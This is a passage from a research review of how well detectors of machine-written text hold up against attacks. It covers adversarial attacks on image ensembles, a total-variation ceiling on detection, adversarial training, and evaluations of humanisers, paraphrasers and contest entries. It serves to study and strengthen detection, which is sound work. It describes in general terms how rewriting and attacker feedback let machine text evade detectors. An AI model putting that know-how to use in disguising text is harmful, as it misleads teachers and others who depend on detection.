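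The first two defences had done well against attackers who were unaware of them. In its developers' tests, feature squeezing was 99.74% accurate at telling altered images from normal ones. Warren He and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the system, including the network's parameters and the defence. They tried to alter about 100 images for each test and measured how large the changes had to be to fool the system.

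| Combined defence | Images that got through | Size of the change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, handwritten digits | All | 23% larger than for its stronger part alone |
| Feature squeezing, photographs | All | 36% smaller than for its stronger part alone |
| Specialists+1, handwritten digits | All | 81% larger than with no defence |
| Three detectors, photographs | All | 60% larger than with no defence |

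The changes had been so small to begin with that He and colleagues still describe them as small or imperceptible after an 81% increase. The attack on specialists+1 made every classifier that could output the attacker's chosen label do so, so the ensemble gave the wrong answer with the highest possible confidence. The attacks on feature squeezing probably did not always find the smallest change that would work, which would explain the odd result on photographs. That result doesn't mean that adding a part made the defence weaker.

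He and colleagues suggest that the combinations failed partly because their members shared weaknesses. Images designed to fool just one of the three detectors also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. But the low end of that range suggests shared weaknesses are not the whole explanation. Two detectors that rarely fail on the same image by accident can still both fail on an image designed to fool both.

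This undermines the arithmetic in favour of ensembles. The earlier estimate that 0.8% of texts evade all three independent detectors applies only to texts altered without regard to the ensemble. An adaptive attacker searches for versions that evade all three, and needs only one acceptable version of each text.

### Would more members, or better-trained ones, help?

Three weak defences may be too few. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) built ensembles with 22 members for photographs and 72 for handwritten digits. Each member classifies the image after a different transformation, such as a rotation or a shift. Against attackers who knew nothing about the defence, these ensembles usually beat adversarial training.

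Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the 22-member majority-vote ensemble. When only small changes were allowed, 7.4% of the altered images fooled the ensemble. With the largest changes allowed, 71.8% did, and the average image fooled 18 of the 22 members. These images took about 34 seconds each to produce, 170 times as long as images made without regard to the defence. They were also heavily distorted, so a person might well notice.

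These results support the modest claim that a large and varied ensemble makes attacks slower and easier to notice. Meng and colleagues also suggest adding a detector for altered images. In a test on images of digits, it caught 89.8% of the attacker's images, but the attacker was not trying to fool it. They had also adapted it from one of the three detectors that He and colleagues had already beaten. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports adaptive attacks on ensembles of the same general type and concludes that these ensembles are less robust than expected.

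Better-trained ensemble members are a more promising answer. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks, alone and in pairs, on a set of small photographs. The attacker could see the whole system and revise each image 20 or 500 times. The table shows how often each system still chose the right label.

| System | 20 revisions | 500 revisions |
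|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 9% | 4% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 38% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 45% | 44% |
| One larger network, adversarial training | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | not reported | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% | 52% |

The second row shows how a weak test can mislead. When the attacker stopped after 20 revisions, combining two ordinary networks seemed to raise accuracy from 9% to 38%, but the benefit vanished when the attacker made more revisions. The adversarially trained systems' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that their robustness was real.

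Combining networks did help once they were adversarially trained. The pair trained together beat both the separately trained pair and the larger single network by five points. In joint training, the attacker targets the average of the two networks' predictions, so the pair learns to resist the attack it later faces. Even so, the best pair misclassified 48% of attacked images. It also misclassified 13% of unaltered images, compared with 5% for an ordinary network.

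Later work on images also favours adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a network that combines predictions from several of its own layers and several resolutions of the image. It was 62% accurate on one set of photographs under a standard collection of attacks, but 11% under attacks designed for it. On a harder set, its accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues say that every defence without a mathematical guarantee has been broken, except those based on adversarial training.

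Researchers can also overstate how well an attack works. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed. The figures above come from the corrected version.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. A network trained against an attack that often fails does not learn to resist one that works. Similarly, REACT's detector was easier to fool when it was trained against a weaker attacker.

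The image evidence on auxiliary tasks is more favourable. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on several tasks resisted attacks on individual tasks better, and that attacks became harder as the attacker had to disrupt more tasks at once. Only the first result helps much here, because someone disguising machine text needs to change only one prediction, from "machine" to "human". The attack succeeds even if the detector still names the right generator family or subject.

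### What carries over from images to text

The lesson about testing carries over fully. The general form of the ensemble argument also carries over, because an attacker who can see the combined verdict does not need to beat each member separately.

The numbers from He and colleagues' image experiments do not carry over to text. An attacker can change each of an image's thousands of pixel values by an amount too small to see. A word either stays or becomes another word, and a few bad substitutions can make a sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. Fooling an extra ensemble member may therefore be much harder for a text attacker than it was for the attackers in those experiments, so the fact that all the images got through is not evidence that all texts would.

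Text attackers have more freedom than image attackers in one respect. An image attacker usually has to stay close to the original picture, but readers of a disguised essay have no original to compare it with. A text attacker can therefore change every sentence, as long as the result is readable and makes the right points. The image experiments limited pixel changes, but no equivalent limit applies to an attacker who rewrites whole passages.

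The strongest image results also assume that the attacker has access to the network's parameters, which the operator of a commercial text detector can keep secret. Keeping them secret and limiting how many texts each user submits should slow an attacker down, though GREATER's attacker succeeded without the parameters.

### A ceiling on every detector

The mathematical argument begins with the total variation distance, or TV, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a question had only four possible answers, and that people and a language model chose among them with these probabilities:

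| Answer | Human | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| C | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| D | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, here half of 40 percentage points, or 0.2. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when people and machines never write the same text. For real writing, the table would need a row for every possible text.

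TV is also the largest gap between the machine and human probabilities for any group of texts. In the example, the gap is largest for C and D. A detector that flags both catches 50% of machine texts and wrongly flags 30% of human ones, a gap of 20 points. Every detector flags some group of texts, so its catch rate can never exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV.

Sadasivan et al., in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, connect this distance to AUROC, which is the average catch rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. If TV is 0.2, the highest possible catch rate rises from 20% at an FPR of zero to 100% at an FPR of 80%, and stays there. Its average is 0.6 over the first 80% of the range and 1 over the rest, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The same calculation for any distance gives

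AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a companion result. When human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can achieve is (1 − TV)/2. Together, these limits look like this:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible catch rate at 1% FPR | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
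| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

Even the best detector may fall short of the AUROC limit. The best detector for the four answers scores each one by its machine probability divided by its human probability. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) describes detectors of this kind as reaching the limit for any two distributions, but here the AUROC is only 0.61, below the limit of 0.68. Reaching that limit would require some texts that only machines write, some that only people write, and a remainder that both write equally often.

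The limit also applies to ensembles. Each member computes a score from the text, and a rule combines the scores into one verdict. However many members there are, the whole system still flags some texts and passes others, so mathematically it is one detector. Choosing members at random for each text doesn't help either, because the average of several detectors within the limit is also within it.

The same limit applies to adversarial training and auxiliary tasks, because they change which texts a detector flags but not the distance between human and machine writing. They can still be very useful below that limit. If the best possible detector would catch 80% of attacked texts and the current one catches 30%, a better defence could gain up to 50 percentage points.

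### How close is today's text to the ceiling?

A successful detector gives a minimum for the distance between human and machine writing today, since TV must be at least the detector's catch rate minus its FPR. The bound alone doesn't give the distance itself, and nobody can calculate it exactly because that would require the probability of every possible essay. MELD caught 99.24% of machine texts on RAID at 1% FPR, attacks included, so the distance there must be about 0.98 or more, apart from sampling error. This holds even though MELD had trained on similar texts, because the bound covers every detector regardless of its training.

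For RAID's texts, the ceiling is not a practical obstacle. It could become one if language models improve or attackers rewrite their output more skilfully. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under strong assumptions, repeated rewriting can bring the distance close to zero, though requirements on meaning and quality can slow this.

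An attacker who beats one detector has not shown that the distance between human and machine text is small, since another detector might still catch the same texts. The empirical argument therefore concerns weaknesses in actual detectors, which may perform far below the limit that the theoretical argument describes. Schnell adds that there is no single distribution of human writing. Novelists, schoolchildren and scientists using a second language all write differently, so a large distance for one group does not guarantee a large distance for another.

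### More text from the same author

The best-known reply to the bound is that a detector may have more than one text to work with. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that the distance between whole collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, provided the two distributions they come from differ even slightly.

The four-answer example shows how much this can help. With one answer, the best detector at a 1% false positive rate catches only 2% of machine texts, by flagging answer D one time in ten. If an author submits 25 independent answers, all human or all machine, and the detector flags the author when at least 14 are C or D, it catches about 35% of machine authors and wrongly flags 0.6% of human ones. With 100 answers and a threshold of 42, it catches about 96% and wrongly flags 0.7%. The distance for a single answer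 is 0.2 in all three cases.

This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to whatever text the detector is given. A collection of 100 texts has its own TV, which is much larger than that of one text. Schnell notes that extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but steady improvement towards zero error requires further assumptions.

Those assumptions matter for a single long document, because its sentences are not independent samples and a person may have written some of them. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) accounts for the second problem in its analysis of texts built from independent parts. Its bound on the chance of error shrinks as exp(−(1 − a)²TV²N/2), where N is the number of parts and a is the share of the machine text that resembles human writing. If a is one half, the detector needs four times as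 many parts for the same guarantee as when a is zero.

An attacker can also disguise every text in the collection. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance. If the disguise cuts this distance from 0.2 to 0.02, the requirement rises a hundredfold, from about 100 answers to about 10,000 in the example. A website investigating a prolific spam account could conceivably have that much text, but a teacher with one essay does not.

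## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

The mathematical ceiling leaves room for better training to help, but experiments are needed to show how much. Researchers use "robust" for success on three different tests, and a detector can pass one and fail another. In the easiest, the detector faces the same kinds of attack it trained on. A harder test uses a new attack similar to one in the training data, such as a paraphrasing tool the developer never had. The hardest uses machine text unlike anything in the training data, disguised or not.

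### Attacks the detector trained on

Teja and colleagues give an unusually full breakdown of seen attacks. They first compared seven transformers on unaltered news texts and chose ModernBERT for the rest of the work because it did best, catching 94.3% of machine texts at 1% FPR. They then applied 18 kinds of attack to machine texts, from typing errors to merged sentences, plus one mixture at each level (character, word and sentence). They added the attacked texts to the training data with the correct label. They call this adversarial training, but it is augmentation in the sense used here, because they produced the attacked texts in a single batch before training began.

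The test repeated the same attacks on texts held out from training. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Caught at 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 0.998 |
| Changed punctuation | 96.9% | 0.998 |
| Deleted characters | 84.3% | 0.986 |
| Synonyms | 69.6% | 0.962 |
| Inserted words | 56.1% | 0.981 |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 0.935 |
| Look-alike letters | 43.5% | 0.967 |
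| Mixed character-level changes | 59.3% | 0.961 |
| Mixed word-level changes | 53.3% | 0.940 |
| Mixed sentence-level changes | 48.8% | 0.921 |

Even on attacks it had trained on, the detector missed about half of the texts with mixed sentence-level changes, although its AUROC still looked excellent. Teja and colleagues conclude that augmentation works against surface noise but fails once an attack rewrites the text while keeping its meaning. They call the point of failure the "semantic evasion threshold".

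The catch rate is lowest for look-alike letters, which leave every word in place. Normalisation should undo that attack, so stopping it doesn't have to depend on training. Paraphrase has no such remedy, so its 51.2% catch rate is more worrying.

The spread also means that a single average is of little use, because it depends on the mix of attacks. If 80% of attacked texts contained invisible characters and 20% were paraphrases, this detector would catch 89% overall. With the proportions reversed, it would catch 61%.

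The exact percentages are uncertain because the test set, a tenth of the corpus, has only about 109 texts by people. An FPR of 1% therefore means one wrongly flagged text, and the loosest threshold that flags only one of 109 has about a one-in-six chance of flagging more than 3% of human writing in general. Teja and colleagues also don't report how ModernBERT performed on the attacks before augmentation. The nearest substitute for that comparison is Binoculars, which wasn't trained on attacks. It detected 85.7% of unaltered machine texts but only 0.5% of those with mixed sentence-level changes. Augmentation probably helped a great deal, but the study can't show how much of ModernBERT's advantage came from it.

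### Telling the detector how much a text has changed

Teja and colleagues propose an alternative called PIFE (perturbation-invariant feature engineering). It first normalises the text, then measures how far the original was from the normalised version. The measures include:

- the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other
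- the overlap between the two vocabularies
- the similarity of the two versions' meanings, according to a language model's numerical summaries of them.

The classifier receives these numbers along with the original text. If an attacker has replaced twelve letters with look-alikes and normalisation puts them back, the Levenshtein distance is 12. PIFE keeps that distance as a possible sign of tampering, whereas ordinary normalisation would discard it. The classifier learns from the training labels what the distance indicates.

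PIFE did much better than augmentation. At 1% FPR, it caught 92.1% of texts with look-alike letters, 85.4% of paraphrases and 82.6% of texts with mixed sentence-level changes. Its lead on the mixed changes was 34 points at 1% FPR and 26 points at 5% FPR, so a single odd human text is unlikely to explain the lead.

The paraphrase result is hard to explain, though. Cleaning can restore a swapped letter, but a fluent paraphrase contains nothing obvious to restore, so it should already be close to its normalised form. The explanation may lie in how Teja and colleagues built the data. They write in one place that they attacked the whole corpus, and in another that the training set contained original human and machine texts and attacked machine texts. If they never altered the human texts, large distances from the normalised form would occur almost only in machine texts, and PIFE's measure of that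 distance would partly reveal the label. Such a detector would score very well in this test but would misclassify human writing with many typing errors as machine text.

The plain augmented detector could have exploited the same imbalance, but PIFE's classifier receives the clue directly as a number. Altering the human test texts in the same ways and counting how many are wrongly flagged as machine-written would settle whether PIFE relies on it. Teja and colleagues also leave to future work any test against attackers who query the detector and try to keep PIFE's measures small, so the 82.6% applies only to attackers who didn't know what PIFE was measuring.

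### New rewriting tools

A classifier that withstands the attacks it was trained on may still fail against others. In the GREATER experiments, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier whose training data was augmented with small edits still missed more than half of paraphrases. Training may protect better against a new attack of a familiar kind, because two paraphrasing tools, for example, may leave similar traces.

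Commercial "humanisers" rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanisers and paraphrasers and trained a detector to withstand them. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They fine-tuned two versions of a language model with about 12 billion parameters, roughly 80 times as many as ModernBERT. The baseline version saw no humanised text. The other version, also called DAMAGE, was trained on data that included 0.68% humanised text, which they repeated 18 times to give it more influence.

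DAMAGE's training recipe avoids the weakness that may affect PIFE. Masrour and colleagues also put human documents through the humanisers and kept the label "human". Signs of humanising therefore appeared under both labels, so the detector couldn't treat them as proof of machine writing. Leaving these documents out lowered DAMAGE's catch rate at a 5% false positive rate from 98.3% to 96.8%, so including them seems to have helped a little.

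The main test used student essays, many of them by people learning English, and machine-written counterparts:

| Detector | Humanised text caught at 5% FPR | Humanised text caught at default threshold | Human essays flagged at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.40% |
| GPTZero | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.47% |
| Baseline | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| DAMAGE | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.40% |

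At the default thresholds, training on humanised text seems to raise the catch rate by 24 points, but DAMAGE also flagged about 34 of every 1,000 human essays, compared with three for the baseline. With both detectors set to an FPR of 5%, the gain is only 2.5 points. This is still worthwhile, as the share of missed texts falls from 4.3% to 1.7%. But most of the robustness was present before the detector was trained on any humanised text, and probably came from the large network and the varied training data. Masrour and colleagues don't compare the two versions at 1% FPR, where the gap could be wider.

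Training on more attacked data had mixed results. DAMAGE trained only on output from humanisers that produced fluent text. When Masrour and colleagues added output from the clumsier ones, the catch rate at 5% FPR rose slightly, to 98.9%, but the FPR at the default threshold rose to 6.0%. A plausible reason is that the clumsier output resembles the writing of struggling students.

Masrour and colleagues say that DAMAGE also handles humanisers absent from its training. Their main results average all the tools together, so they don't show how much detection drops from familiar tools to new ones. A better test of a new attack is the rewriting model they built to fool DAMAGE, using examples that had already got past it. At the default threshold, DAMAGE caught 93.2% of 2,000 essays after this model had rewritten them, compared with 100% before. At 5% FPR it caught all of them, so the essays that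 escaped must have scored only just below the default threshold.

This is good evidence of protection against one determined but fairly simple attacker. Masrour and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and the attacking model had only one round of training, whereas GREATER's attacker kept querying the detector and improving.

### The winner of PAN 2025

Contests can test detectors on new attacks more fairly, because the organisers keep the attacks secret. PAN, a long-running series of contests on identifying authors, held one for detectors in 2025. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set with texts disguised in several undisclosed ways, texts from rival teams whose job was to fool the detectors, and texts from OpenAI's o1 model, which the organisers had kept out of the training data. The best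 of the 24 submitted detectors had an average score of 0.99 across several measures, and the organisers' best baseline reached 0.92.

The mdok system came first in both of the contest's tasks, according to *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026). *mdok of KInIT* (Macko, 2025) describes a deliberately simple system, a single fine-tuned language model (Qwen3-14B). Its only training on attacks came from putting look-alike letters into a small portion of the texts.

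Macko's choice of validation data was more unusual. During training, a developer saves several versions of a detector and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of texts. If those texts resemble the training data, that version may simply be the one that has best learned their shared quirks. Macko instead used MIX2k, a set of 2,000 texts from 18 existing collections, covering 75 generators and seven languages.

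The official validation set could hardly have helped Macko choose a model, because all five fine-tuned language models had an AUROC above 0.997 on it. On MIX2k they ranged from 0.571 to 0.648, and the full recipe raised the best of them to 0.700. The published AUROCs for these detectors on MIX2k equal their accuracies to four decimal places, so Macko probably computed them from yes-or-no predictions, and the underlying scores might separate the texts better. Since mdok was chosen for its performance on MIX2k, even 70% accuracy is probably a slight overestimate.

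A detector can win a contest full of secret attacks with a score of 0.99 and still misclassify three in ten texts from other collections. The contest's attacks were new to mdok, but most of the underlying material was not, since the test drew heavily on the same collections of essays, news and nineteenth-century fiction as the training data. Some of the attacks were also poor. The paraphraser used by Bevendorff and colleagues often produced long strings of punctuation or apparently random words. The best of the rival teams' texts were much harder to detect, and the hardest set fooled the detectors about 63% of the time on average.

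Macko changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the look-alike letters contributed. An earlier version of the recipe provides a somewhat better comparison. Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained the same network, mDeBERTa, with and without an enlarged training set. The additions were about 120,000 attacked machine texts, including paraphrases and texts translated into another language and back, and many more human texts. These are the AUROC scores:

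| Test texts | Without additions | With additions |
|---|---|---|
| News, familiar | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Social media, familiar | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| SemEval, mostly unfamiliar | 0.831 | 0.867 |
| MIX, mostly unfamiliar | 0.550 | 0.667 |

Macko and colleagues report a 21% improvement, which is the relative gain on MIX, from 0.550 to 0.667. These tests involved no deliberate attack, so the gain suggests that attacked training texts can also help with unfamiliar writing. The extra human texts could be responsible instead, as there is no version with only one of the two additions.

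The practical gain on MIX was also tiny. With the additions, mDeBERTa caught 5% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, no better than flagging texts at random. Gemma-2-9b, a much larger network, caught 52% with the same training data. The network apparently mattered at least as much as the attacks it was trained on.

### A paraphraser kept out of training

The clearest way to test transfer is to train a detector on one paraphraser and test it on another. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, with a detector that sorts texts into four classes: human, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI and fully AI-generated. They started from news articles, very short stories and the introductions of computer-science papers, and used GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the AI versions. They augmented the training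 data using DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023, and tested the detector against GPT-5.1, which was not used in training.

The table shows the detector's accuracy on texts that included GPT-5.1's paraphrases. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25%.

| Texts | AI versions by | Ordinary training | With DIPPER paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-4o | 62.1% | 86.9% |
| News | Claude | 49.0% | 81.3% |
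| Stories | GPT-4o | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Stories | Claude | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| Introductions | GPT-4o | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| Introductions | Claude | 50.3% | 72.9% |

Training on one paraphraser helped against the other in five of the six cases. On news, the gains were large and most of the protection transferred to the other paraphraser. Two detectors were about 95% accurate when the test used DIPPER, and 8 to 14 points less accurate when it used GPT-5.1.

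The exception is the set of introductions with AI versions by GPT-4o, where accuracy on paraphrased texts fell by 12 points. It fell by the same amount on unparaphrased texts, from 72.9% to 60.8%, so the augmentation seems to have made the detector worse in general. The set started from only 204 human introductions, which may have been too few for so many added paraphrases. Zhao and colleagues describe the gains from augmentation as consistent, which is true of the news texts but not of all their data.

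The overall gains matter less to people who only want to catch fully machine-written text, because most of the improvement on news came from the human class and the two classes of AI-edited text. Ordinary training already gave an F1 of about 0.98 for fully AI-generated news after GPT-5.1 paraphrased it. Augmentation left that score at 0.99 for GPT-4o's articles and lowered it to 0.94 for Claude's.

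Zhao and colleagues also paraphrased only the texts with some AI involvement, an imbalance that Masrour and colleagues took care to avoid. A detector trained on this data could learn that any trace of paraphrasing rules out a human author. That would help with GPT-5.1's paraphrases, but it would be unfair to someone who put their own essay through a paraphraser, since the essay would still count as human under Zhao and colleagues' rule that paraphrasing doesn't change the class.

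Adding a quarter of the available paraphrases to the training data produced most of the gain in accuracy. On DIPPER's paraphrases of news, accuracy was 77.0% with no paraphrases in training, 90.8% with a quarter of them and 94.8% with all of them. Adding texts that DIPPER had paraphrased twice brought no clear benefit.

Other evidence on paraphrases supports this. *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024) reports that retraining on attacked texts helped most against paraphrasing and look-alike letters. RADAR's training against one paraphraser also helped against paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Paraphrasers are themselves language models, so it makes sense that their outputs have something in common.

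### RADAR on newer text

This kind of robustness can be of little use on unfamiliar text, as RADAR's scores on the RAID leaderboard show. Li, Wan and colleagues include these scores in their comparison with MELD, the detector with several auxiliary tasks. RADAR's AUROC was 0.819 both with and without attacks. At 1% FPR, it caught 48.09% of unattacked machine texts and 43.12% when attacked texts were included.

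Under attack, RADAR's catch rate fell by five points and ModernBERT-Detect's by ten, but ModernBERT-Detect still caught 88% of the texts, about twice as many as RADAR. Both detectors kept about 90% of their original catch rate, so RADAR lost fewer points mostly because it caught fewer texts to begin with. RADAR does well by the usual standard of robustness, a small loss under attack, but so would a detector that flags 1% of all texts at random, because no attack would lower its catch rate.

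On MELD-eval, which uses newer generators, RADAR caught 1.3% of machine texts at 1% FPR, close to the 1% that random flagging would catch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 2.2% for Claude-Haiku-4.5. RADAR's AUROC was still 0.761, so its scores contained some information, but about 1% of human texts must have scored higher than nearly all of the machine texts.

RADAR's results on the student essays in the DAMAGE study show that a detector can withstand an attack and still detect poorly. At its default threshold, RADAR caught 71% of machine texts before humanising and 79% after, but it also flagged 52% of the human essays. At 5% FPR, it did no better than chance, catching 3.3% of unaltered machine text and 5.1% of humanised text.

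Newer generators can be detected, despite RADAR's failure. ModernBERT-Detect caught most of the machine texts in MELD-eval, although it had not trained on those generators either. RADAR's training texts came from the language models of 2023. Training against a paraphraser could strengthen what RADAR learned from those texts, but not supply examples of later models or other kinds of writing.

### Styles outside the training data

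Deliberate changes of style can cause the same failure without a new generator. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, retrained a RoBERTa detector on texts from evasion methods that had done well in the 2025 contest. The winning method had evaded an ordinary detector 57% to 99% of the time, depending on the generator. Retraining cut this to 2.5% or less, and the new detector wrongly flagged at most 4% of held-out human texts. However, it still missed machine text in some styles that were absent from its training data, and adding human writing in one such style did not help.

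Detectors with different training data caught much of what the retrained one missed. Galat and Rizoiu tested a committee of three detectors trained on the contest's data but not on the evasive texts. In three styles, the retrained detector missed at least 65% of the machine texts, while the committee's members missed no more than 19% on average. The retrained detector caught more than 90% of the texts in some styles that usually got past the committee. In one style, most of the machine texts got past both.

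## Do the members of an ensemble fail on different texts?

In Galat and Rizoiu's experiment, detectors trained on different data missed different styles of machine text. An ensemble depends on such differences, but an attack can remove them, so the members' errors need to be compared on both the original and the altered text.

### Neural features and simple statistics

Crothers, Japkowicz and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Adversarial Robustness of Neural-Statistical Features in Detection of Generative Transformers*. They represented each text as two lists of numbers. The first held 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa, which they had not fine-tuned for detection. The second held ten statistics, including two readability scores, counts of clichés and idioms, and how closely the word frequencies followed a pattern typical of human writing. They trained the same kind of simple classifier, a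 linear support vector machine, on each list and on the two lists joined.

The training data was human web text and the output of a small version of GPT-2. On new text from that generator, accuracy was 77.0% with the RoBERTa features, 70.3% with the statistics and 80.0% with both together. RoBERTa's advantage over the statistics shrank to 0.3 points on a larger GPT-2, and on GPT-3 the statistics did better, at 58.5% against 56.6%. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy on all three generators.

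Crothers and colleagues then attacked 200 texts with two published methods. TextFooler swaps words for synonyms, and DeepWordBug makes small spelling changes. Both use the classifier's confidence as feedback. The attacks tried to get machine texts classified as human and human texts classified as machine-written, so these accuracies cover both.

| Features | Before any attack | After synonym swaps | After spelling changes |
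|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.0% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Statistics | 70.5% | 59.5% | 68.0% |
| Both joined | 81.0% | 58.5% | 74.5% |

Joining the lists kept the neural features' accuracy on unaltered text and most of the statistics' robustness. After synonym swaps, the joined classifier was one point less accurate than the statistics alone, a difference of two texts. The test was also harder than most tests of ensembles, because the attacker got feedback from the joined classifier itself.

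However, the choice of attacks may have favoured the statistics. Readability scores depend heavily on sentence length, which swapping or misspelling words hardly changes. Crothers and colleagues did not test an attack that rewrote whole sentences, which could have done much more damage.

They also measured how the synonym swaps affected the writing, using MAUVE, a score for how closely a body of text resembles human text. Successful attacks lowered the score by 0.012 for the RoBERTa features, 0.036 for the joined list and 0.095 for the statistics. Successful attacks on the statistics therefore seem to reduce the quality of the writing more, though the 0.095 figure comes from 22 texts at most.

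Crothers and colleagues use "ensemble" for their joined system, which is a single classifier with a longer list of inputs. Their results show that the same attack affects two kinds of evidence very differently, but not how often two complete detectors would miss the same text.

### Counting the texts that two detectors both miss

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tests whether two detectors fail on different texts by counting the texts that both flag and comparing the total with the number expected if their errors were independent. It also reports the correlation between their verdicts.

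Binoculars caught 72.0% of the machine texts from RAID, and an open version of Pangram caught 72.7%. Both would miss about 8% of those texts if their errors were independent, and about 27% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The separate catch rates are the same in either case, so catch rates alone can't show whether combining detectors will help.

On text that people had written together with a language model, Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. At least 60% of these texts must therefore have been flagged by Pangram alone, and adding Binoculars could raise Pangram's total by at most six percentage points. Some of the gap may come from a difference in how much AI-generated text a document must contain before each detector flags it. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than 75% AI-generated, while Pangram flagged at least a quarter of those that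 were less than 25% AI-generated.

*LLMTrace* (2025) ranks generators by how well each of two detectors with different network designs handled them. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order, so there was only modest overlap in which generators were hard for each detector. This is encouraging for the use of ensembles against new generators, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker alters the text.

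### Two contest entries

Pudasaini, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Text Detection with Frozen Pretrained Encoders and Ensemble Learning*, describe an entry to the PAN 2025 contest. They fine-tuned six networks on the contest's training texts and combined the best five in six ways, including soft voting, a weighted average, stacking, and methods that trained many small classifiers on the members' probabilities.

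On the contest's validation texts, the best single network, DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.977. All six combinations scored between 0.985 and 0.989, so the choice of method made little difference. The best combination roughly halved the gap between DeBERTa's F1 and a perfect score of 1.

The benefit mostly disappeared on 3,000 texts from another contest, COLING 2025. The best single network there was Longformer, with an F1 of 0.838. The five combinations with published scores ranged from 0.820 to 0.840, and only one of them beat Longformer, by 0.002. (The paper's conclusion gives the best ensemble 0.872, which doesn't match its results table.)

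An ensemble could still be useful when a developer can't tell which model will do best on new texts. Longformer had the lowest score of the six on the PAN texts, so a developer would have had no reason to choose it. The natural choice, DeBERTa, scored only 0.808 on COLING, while soft voting scored 0.832. But freezing DeBERTa's first five layers during fine-tuning raised its score to 0.835, so changing how one network was trained helped as much as combining several. Pudasaini and colleagues did not report separate results for attacked texts.

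Mobin and Islam (2025), in *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3*, did test the same systems with and without attacks. The contest used RAID, and they trained on about a tenth of its public data, including attacked texts. Their first member was a fine-tuned RoBERTa. They added OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and then BERT, and averaged the members' probabilities with weights based on each one's confidence in the right answers:

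Pᵢ = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

wᵢ = [1/(Pᵢ − 1)] / Σ [1/(Pⱼ − 1)]

Here pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the correct label of a text, and N is the number of texts. Mobin and Islam call P a perplexity, but it measures the detector's surprise at the labels and not at the words. If one member typically gives the right label a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.90, their weights are 0.68 and 0.32. These are the shares of machine texts that each system caught:

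| System | Unattacked texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| RoBERTa and OpenAI's detector | 82.6% | 76.0% |
| RoBERTa, OpenAI's detector and BERT | 82.5% | 74.9% |

The two-member ensemble was 1.3 points better than RoBERTa on unattacked text but 4.1 points worse on attacked text. Mobin and Islam therefore used the ensemble for the first part of the contest and RoBERTa alone for the second. They did not test why the ensemble lost its advantage. The simplest explanation is that the attacks hurt the added members more than RoBERTa, and the added members' weights were then too high. Shportko and Verbitsky saw a similar loss when paraphrasing weakened Binoculars in their stack.

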